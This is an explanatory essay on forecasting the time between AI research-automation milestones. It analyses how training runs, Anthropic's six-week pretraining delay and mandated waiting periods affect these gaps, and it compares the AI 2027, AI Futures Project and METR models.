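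How much retraining slows an accelerating feedback loop depends on whether training runs get shorter. In Forethought's theoretical analysis, runs shrink gradually as progress speeds up, and retraining makes the acceleration take only about 20% longer. A spreadsheet simulation in the same study starts just before the acceleration, when runs are still long. If the first run takes 100 days, the acceleration takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and lasts more than ten months unless the other assumptions are very extreme. With a 30-day run, it takes about twice as long and lasts more than seven months.

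These minimum lengths do not apply if companies can greatly improve their models without pretraining new ones, for example through more reinforcement learning. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra eight weeks apart, which is less time than a typical training run takes. Astra may still have required a long run, because a company can start training one model before it finishes another.

The AI Futures Project added training time to its forecasting model in August 2026. The old version let software improvements take effect without anyone training a new AI. The new version simulates the leading AI's training run, so improvements take effect only after that run. The group found that this change made progress after Automated Coder somewhat slower and very fast scenarios less likely.

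Kokotajlo and Lifland's 2025 simulation, one of the group's older estimates, put the time from a superhuman coder to a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) at about four months. That leaves time for one three-month training run. The multiplier could still rise from 5 to 25 in that time, but most of the increase would have to come from a single new model or from improvements that don't need a full run.

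Halstead thinks the model may still leave out delays like retraining, since the group had overlooked retraining until recently. To allow for them, Halstead gives each simulated path a 25% chance of having a six-month minimum between Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A path that would have taken two months has a 25% chance of taking six instead, while a two-year path isn't affected.

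A forecaster shouldn't add three months for training to an interval based on METR's trend. METR dates models by their release, so the trend already includes the time companies spent training them. If training always takes three months, it delays both thresholds equally and lengthens the interval only by limiting how much progress can speed up.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Companies can also slow down on purpose. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the announcement as part of a follow-up to Amodei's September essay calling for slower AI development.

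*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's reasons for the delay. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models required higher standards of alignment and security than it had at the time, so it wanted to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

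In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but thinks companies need to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project's model gives a much smaller effect. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

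A six-week delay in training can lengthen the interval by only a few days, because Anthropic stopped one training run but not its research. Its researchers can keep looking for better algorithms with the models they already have and use what they find in the January run. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, six weeks of research makes training about 13% more efficient. The January model should therefore be better than one started in November.

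Anthropic mainly loses six weeks of the new model's help with research. Suppose that model would have made overall progress 6% faster than the current one does (an invented figure). Over 42 days without it, Anthropic would lose about two and a half days of progress. This calculation is much simpler than the group's simulation, but it shows how a figure of that size can arise.

The delay would matter more for a threshold that the postponed model would have crossed. Anthropic might then cross it almost six weeks late, unless further training of its existing models let it cross sooner. The industry's first crossing could be delayed by less. If a competitor were four weeks behind Anthropic, it would cross the threshold four weeks after Anthropic's original date, so Anthropic could delay the first crossing by at most four weeks.

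It is also unclear how much Anthropic changed its plans. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replies that using a public promise as cover would probably prompt a whistleblower. The risk of a whistleblower is a reason to believe Anthropic is keeping its promise, but it is not evidence of when the run would otherwise have started.

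AI had probably already passed the running example's 16-hour threshold when Anthropic began its delay, so if the delay pushed back the 167-hour date, it would lengthen the window. The security work could lengthen it further, because six weeks of better protection might push back the end of the window by more than two or three days.

### Waiting periods

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Amodei proposes that the law require a longer wait, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days.

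A recurring delay is more likely to lengthen an interval than a one-time delay, because some of its occurrences fall between the two thresholds. The table gives Lifland's median estimates of the delays for SAR and TED-AI, with the difference between them in the last column. The difference is only a rough guide because the medians come from wide distributions.

| Wait after each new model | Delay to SAR | Delay to TED-AI | Added to the interval |
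|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 60–90 days | 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 1.5–3 months |

The second row assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, assumptions that Lifland calls generous. The first row similarly assumes that Anthropic's experiment continues throughout the period.

Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same group's model separately in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait delays it by 126. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

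Häggström considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six such waits would total 84 days, but they would delay progress by that much only if all research stopped during each one.

Companies can also make up lost time when a restriction ends. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) discusses this problem for a cap on pretraining. While the cap lasts, researchers keep discovering better algorithms that they can't yet use in a larger model. If a company then breaks the cap or regulators relax it, the company can apply all these algorithms at once and return to something close to the original trend. The paper adds that companies might reach SAR under such a cap anyway, by further training the models they already have.

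Catch-up growth of this kind could even make an interval shorter. Suppose a pause delays the lower threshold by six weeks, but the company then catches up and reaches the upper one only two weeks late. Both dangers arrive later, but people have four weeks less between them to prepare for the second.

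## Published forecasts of the gaps between research-automation milestones

Several forecasters have built models that include both the speed-up from automated research and at least some of these delays. The models are best known for their arrival dates, but each also implies the time between successive research milestones. Those gaps range from a few months to many years.

### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

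The forecast behind the *AI 2027* scenario dates from April 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that AI would reach the superhuman coder in March 2027 and estimated the time from there to three later milestones:

- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).** In this version, a SAR had to do the job of the best human AI researcher 30 times as fast, with 30 copies for every researcher the company employs. That is probably harder than the definition the group uses now.
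- **Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR).** Its lead over the best researcher at the company is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one.
- **Artificial superintelligence (ASI).** It has a similar lead over the best human professional at every cognitive task.

For each gap, they guessed how long people working without AI would need, then divided by how much AI would speed up algorithmic progress along the way. For example, they thought people alone would need 19 years to get from SAR to SIAR, and that the multiplier would rise from 25 to 250. If it rises exponentially, its average over the period is:

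(250 − 25) / ln(250 / 25) = 225 / 2.303 = 98

Dividing 19 years by 98 gives 0.19 years, or 2.3 months. The table shows the same calculation for the other gaps and compares the results with the differences between the published median dates.

| Gap | People alone | Multiplier | Calculated time | Between median dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to SAR | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 3.9 months | 4 months |
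| SAR to SIAR | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 2.3 months | 4 months |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 1.4 months | 5 months |

Each step would take people about five times as long as the one before, but the calculated times get shorter because the multiplier grows even faster. If the multiplier stopped growing at 25, the second gap would last nine months and the third almost four years.

The human times are also very uncertain. The four-year figure for the first gap combines several cases. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 25% chance that a superhuman coder would lack only skills that take few resources to train, which people could add in about two years. They gave a 30% chance that the training would need much more computing power and another 30% that it would need a scientific advance; in either case, people would need about five years. In the remaining 15%, the first superhuman coder is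 already a SAR and the gap is zero. For the second gap, their 80% range runs from 2.3 to 380 years, which becomes nine days to almost four years if the multipliers are unchanged.

Forecasters from another group, FutureSearch, put the first gap at 0.55 years, nearly twice Kokotajlo and Lifland's 0.3. The scenario reached ASI nine months after the superhuman coder, faster than the 13 months between the forecast's median dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in February 2026 that, at the 65% pace they had measured, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of fitting into 2027.

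### Why subtracting median dates can mislead

The calculated times in the table add up to seven and a half months, but the median dates are 13 months apart. Most of the difference comes from the long upper tails. If any of the three steps is very slow, the whole path is slow, so the median total is longer than the sum of the three medians.

The 13 months is a true median gap, because the forecast fixes the date of the superhuman coder. The four months between the median dates for SAR and SIAR is not, because both of those dates are uncertain. Suppose there are three equally likely futures:

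| Future | AC | SAR | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| B | 2029 | 2035 | 6 years |
| C | 2031 | 2032 | 1 year |
| Median | 2029 | 2032 | 1 year |

The median dates are three years apart, but the median gap is one year. The median date for Automated Coder (AC) comes from future B and the median date for SAR comes from future C, so subtracting one from the other compares dates from different futures. A forecaster has to calculate the gap within each simulated future and then take the median of those gaps.

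Subtracting dates from different versions of a forecast can give the wrong gap. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028. Subtracting the new AC date from an older date for superintelligence would wrongly add more than a year to the gap.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the forecast from earlier that year with the AI Futures Model, which simulates the path from today's AI to superintelligence in three stages. Its inputs include growth in computing power and human labour, METR's time horizons, and guesses about how quickly AI will acquire particular research skills.

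In the first stage, AI takes over coding until it reaches AC. In the second, it improves its research taste, meaning its skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. This stage ends at SAR, when AI's taste matches the best human researcher's. In the third, AI does all the research. Progress then accelerates if AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Otherwise, progress slows until companies add more computing power.

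The gap from AC to SAR depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's research taste is when it reaches AC, and how quickly that taste improves. The gap could be close to zero if AI's taste is nearly as good as the best researcher's by the time it can do all the coding.

With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow AC within a year and a 43% chance that it would follow within three. The median gap was therefore more than three years, compared with 13 months from the superhuman coder in the older forecast. Lifland's own estimates, which adjusted the model's results by judgement, were 30% and 60%, so the median fell between one and three years. The two main grounds for the adjustment are reasonable: the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips, and a company with abundant AI labour could switch to research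 that needs fewer experiments.

Lifland and colleagues describe a similar adjustment that Halstead made in August 2026. Each simulated gap between AC and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is equally likely to be limited to two years, five years or ten years, or to have no limit. An eight-year gap, for example, has a 25% chance of being cut to five years and a 25% chance of being cut to two. Together, these limits and Halstead's six-month minimum make very long and very short gaps less common.

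### The August 2026 uplift extrapolation

In the same update, Lifland and colleagues introduced a much simpler way to estimate the time from today's AI to AC. It assumes that coding uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x at the time, 20x at AC, and five months per doubling:

1. Uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19.
2. The base-2 logarithm of 19 is 4.25, so this takes 4.25 doublings.
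3. At five months each, they take 21 months.

Lifland and colleagues give the resulting date as May 2028. The doubling time is the weakest of the three inputs. Anthropic's staff surveys imply a doubling time of about two months, which would shorten the interval to eight and a half months. Lifland and colleagues raise the doubling time to 3.5 months, which would make the interval 15 months, because the last survey covered Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

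Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolating uplift, time horizons and revenue gave nearly the same date for AC. The revenue method uses the trend that the leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and it requires a guess about how much revenue a company would have at AC. The agreement is mild evidence at best, because one person guessed the inputs to all three methods. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs but may still have been subconsciously biased.

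### METR's simpler model

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, from February 2026, describes a model with eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Kwa wrote it partly because the larger model's date for AC depended heavily on whether time horizons grow superexponentially. The smaller model doesn't use time horizons.

It instead estimates *f*, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. AI does those tasks so quickly that they take no time, so people can spend all their time on the rest and labour becomes 1 / (1 − *f*) times as productive. The share rises with effective compute *E*, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms:

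f / (1 − f) = (E / E₅₀)^v

*E₅₀* is the level at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* is how quickly automation increases as AI improves. If uplift is 1 / (1 − *f*), the left side of this equation is uplift minus one. So when effective compute grows at a steady rate, uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals, as in Kokotajlo's extrapolation.

METR assumed that in January 2026 algorithms were becoming five times as efficient each year and computing power was growing 2.6-fold, which together multiply effective compute by 13 each year. It put 1/*v* between 1.5 and 4.2. These values imply that uplift minus one doubles every 4.9 to 13.6 months, and that going from 2x to 20x takes between 21 and 58 months. Kokotajlo's estimate almost exactly matches the fast end of METR's range. He and METR disagree about how much AI has to improve to take over the next part of the work.

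(The comparison is rough, because METR's model covers all research tasks and Kokotajlo's uplift covers only coding. METR's model also lets automation speed up the growth of effective compute, which would shorten the longer estimate.)

METR's median date for 99% automation was 2032, about six and a half years after a starting point of 25% to 50% automation. Kwa's assumptions were deliberately conservative. For instance, AI never automates all of the work, so the model can approach SAR but not reach it. The model also leaves out research taste, so it can't estimate any gap after SAR. Apart from *v*, the result depends most on how quickly improvements to algorithms become harder to find.

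### The November 2026 update

METR's report on Anthropic changed these forecasts considerably. On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues published new estimates based largely on their inference that AI had multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7. Anthropic declared its AI R&D threshold met the same day, so the last column of the table also gives the estimated time from that declaration to SAR.

| Method | Date of SAR | Months from 10 November |
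|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a multiplier of 1.7 in November | February 2027 | 3 |
| Research taste keeps improving at its recent pace | July or September 2027 | 8 or 10 |
| Each ECI point adds more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 | 8 or 13 |
| Anthropic's figures on the share of tasks automated | Late 2027 | About 12 |
| Uplift reported by staff keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 | About 19 |

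They also cite a model by Davidson that predicts superintelligence in about a year if software improvements can sustain an acceleration, which would also put SAR in 2027.

A rough calculation reproduces the estimate based on research taste. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) reports that the group assumes AI's research taste improves at the 2025 pace by three standard deviations a year, measured on the spread among human researchers. If skill follows a bell curve, the best of several hundred researchers is about three standard deviations above the median. An AI that matched the median researcher in September 2026 would therefore need a year to reach SAR at the 2025 pace. At 1.7 times that pace, it would need seven months and reach SAR in April 2027, without any further acceleration.

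The filtered AI Futures Model gives the shortest interval because it adds further acceleration and most of the simulations it keeps start with good research taste. It is also the most fragile forecast, because very few of the original simulations reached a multiplier of 1.7 by November, so the filter selects unusual cases. If extra computing power for experiments caused much of the acceleration at Anthropic, as Tadepalli argues, the filter selects the wrong simulations.

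A single measurement of the multiplier also gives little information about how fast it is growing. Lifland and colleagues' forecast became slower when they kept only simulations with a multiplier of 1.2 in May as well as 1.7 in November, because most of the simulations that reached 1.7 in November were rising more steeply than that.

The spread from 3 to 19 months probably understates the uncertainty, since the methods share much of their evidence. The research-taste method is a simplified form of the AI Futures Model, and two others rely at least partly on Anthropic staff's reports of their own uplift.

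The group tried changing its model's parameters and structure to find out why the model had been wrong, but it called this analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. One possible cause is an earlier revision. The December 2025 model had put full coding automation three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model did, in large part because it assumed that AI would help less with research before coding was fully automated.

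The length of the next gap depends on why the forecast was wrong. If AI's research taste is better than the group thought, the time from AC to SAR will be short. But if AI's coding helps research more than the group thought, AC arrives sooner, and AI may still have a lot to learn about choosing experiments.

METR's simpler model also looks too slow if the multiplier of 1.7 is right. Under the square-root conversion used earlier, that multiplier requires 5.8 times the labour. Uplift minus one would then have risen from between 0.33 and 1 in January to 4.8 in November, doubling every 2.6 to 4.4 months. The model's fastest setting gave a doubling time of 4.9 months at January's rate of progress.

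### Whether the acceleration compounds

Four days before the AI Futures Project's update, Cotra argued that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But Cotra also pointed out that because easy ideas run out sooner, the uplift from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace, and has to grow even faster for the pace to keep rising.

In 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that people alone would need 118 years in total to get from a superhuman coder to ASI. If algorithmic progress now runs at 2.5 times its old pace, in the middle of the range Cotra uses, that multiplier would have to double about every six weeks to fit 118 years of work into one year. At the low ends of Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% ranges, the total is only about six years of work, and doubling every five months would be enough.

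Superintelligence within a year would be faster than the uplift figures imply. Under the square-root rule, labour uplift has to quadruple for the multiplier to double, and Anthropic's staff reported that their uplift tripled, from 4x to 12x, over roughly half a year. Reaching superintelligence within a year therefore requires either a sharp further acceleration or much less remaining work than Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated in 2025. They based those estimates largely on intuition, so it is a real possibility that much less work remains.

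The acceleration may not compound. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's speed-up was the same one-off gain that OpenAI got earlier from training reasoning models. That would undermine Cotra's extrapolation and the filtered AI Futures Model. It would weaken the estimate of July or September 2027 less, because that estimate assumes only that the recent pace continues.

Forecasters also disagree about how much AI speeds up research today. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, calculates that if AI made each researcher even seven times as fast, Anthropic should rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, than give up frontier AI. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree.

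OpenAI asked its researchers a question like this. The median researcher would give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of the team's computing power, to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. On the same assumptions, Tadepalli converts these answers into an uplift of about 1.3x, which would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%. The 1.3x uplift is far below 12x, though it understates AI's total help because GPT-5.2 was already useful and the question asked only about the improvement since then.

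Forecasts made with Kokotajlo's August method depend heavily on the starting point. With a doubling time of five months, reaching 20x takes four months (0.8 doublings) from 12x but 30 months (six doublings) from 1.3x. Neither starting value measures coding uplift exactly, but no disagreement about the doubling time in August was large enough to change the forecast by that much.

### From automated AI research to everything else

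Forecasters differ most on the gap from SAR to TED-AI. Lifland and colleagues think SAR will probably arrive in 2027 and give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028, both assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They evidently expect a gap of months. If the chance of SAR in 2027 were, hypothetically, 70%, TED-AI would follow before the end of the year in at least half of the cases where SAR arrived that year.

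Tadepalli objects that this treats TED-AI as one more milestone in AI research. People who expect a long gap after SAR usually think that an AI needs data from outside AI companies to become an expert at medicine or management, and that automated researchers cannot produce this data just by working faster. METR's report covers only AI research, so it gives them no reason to shorten their estimate. The objection seems right, but it doesn't show that the gap is long, and Tadepalli takes no firm position on that.

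ronbodkin's variant of the AI Futures Project's model divides research taste into two skills. The first is predicting which improvements found in small experiments will also work at large scale, which AI can learn from measured results. The second is judging whether a better score reflects anything of real value, which is much harder to check. If both skills improve by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, TED-AI arrives in June 2027, about seven months after the model's publication. If the second skill improves by only 0.5 standard deviations, TED-AI arrives in February 2029, 27 months after publication.

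One assumption therefore adds 20 months, and nobody has measured either rate. METR's judgment-heavy tasks test something similar, but they don't yet show how quickly AI is improving.

Forecasters sometimes disagree about when the gap starts but not about how long it lasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project does, but agrees that TED-AI would follow quickly. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. Patel expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. These forecasts allow for a gap of between a few months and about three years.

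AI academics surveyed in 2023 gave a median date for artificial general intelligence of 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. Even 2047 is about two decades later than the AI Futures Project expects TED-AI. The academics' answers also changed greatly depending on whether the survey asked for the probability of reaching a milestone by a given year or for the year that matched a given probability. The medians are arrival dates, so they don't show how much of the wait would come after SAR.

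Recent results give some reason to doubt dates that far away. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. Experts also underestimated it, but by less. The academics also answered long before METR's report on Anthropic. Anyone who gave a late date because automating AI research seemed far off should now bring that date forward, but there is much less reason to change a forecast that AI will reach SAR soon and then be held up for years by a lack of data from other occupations.
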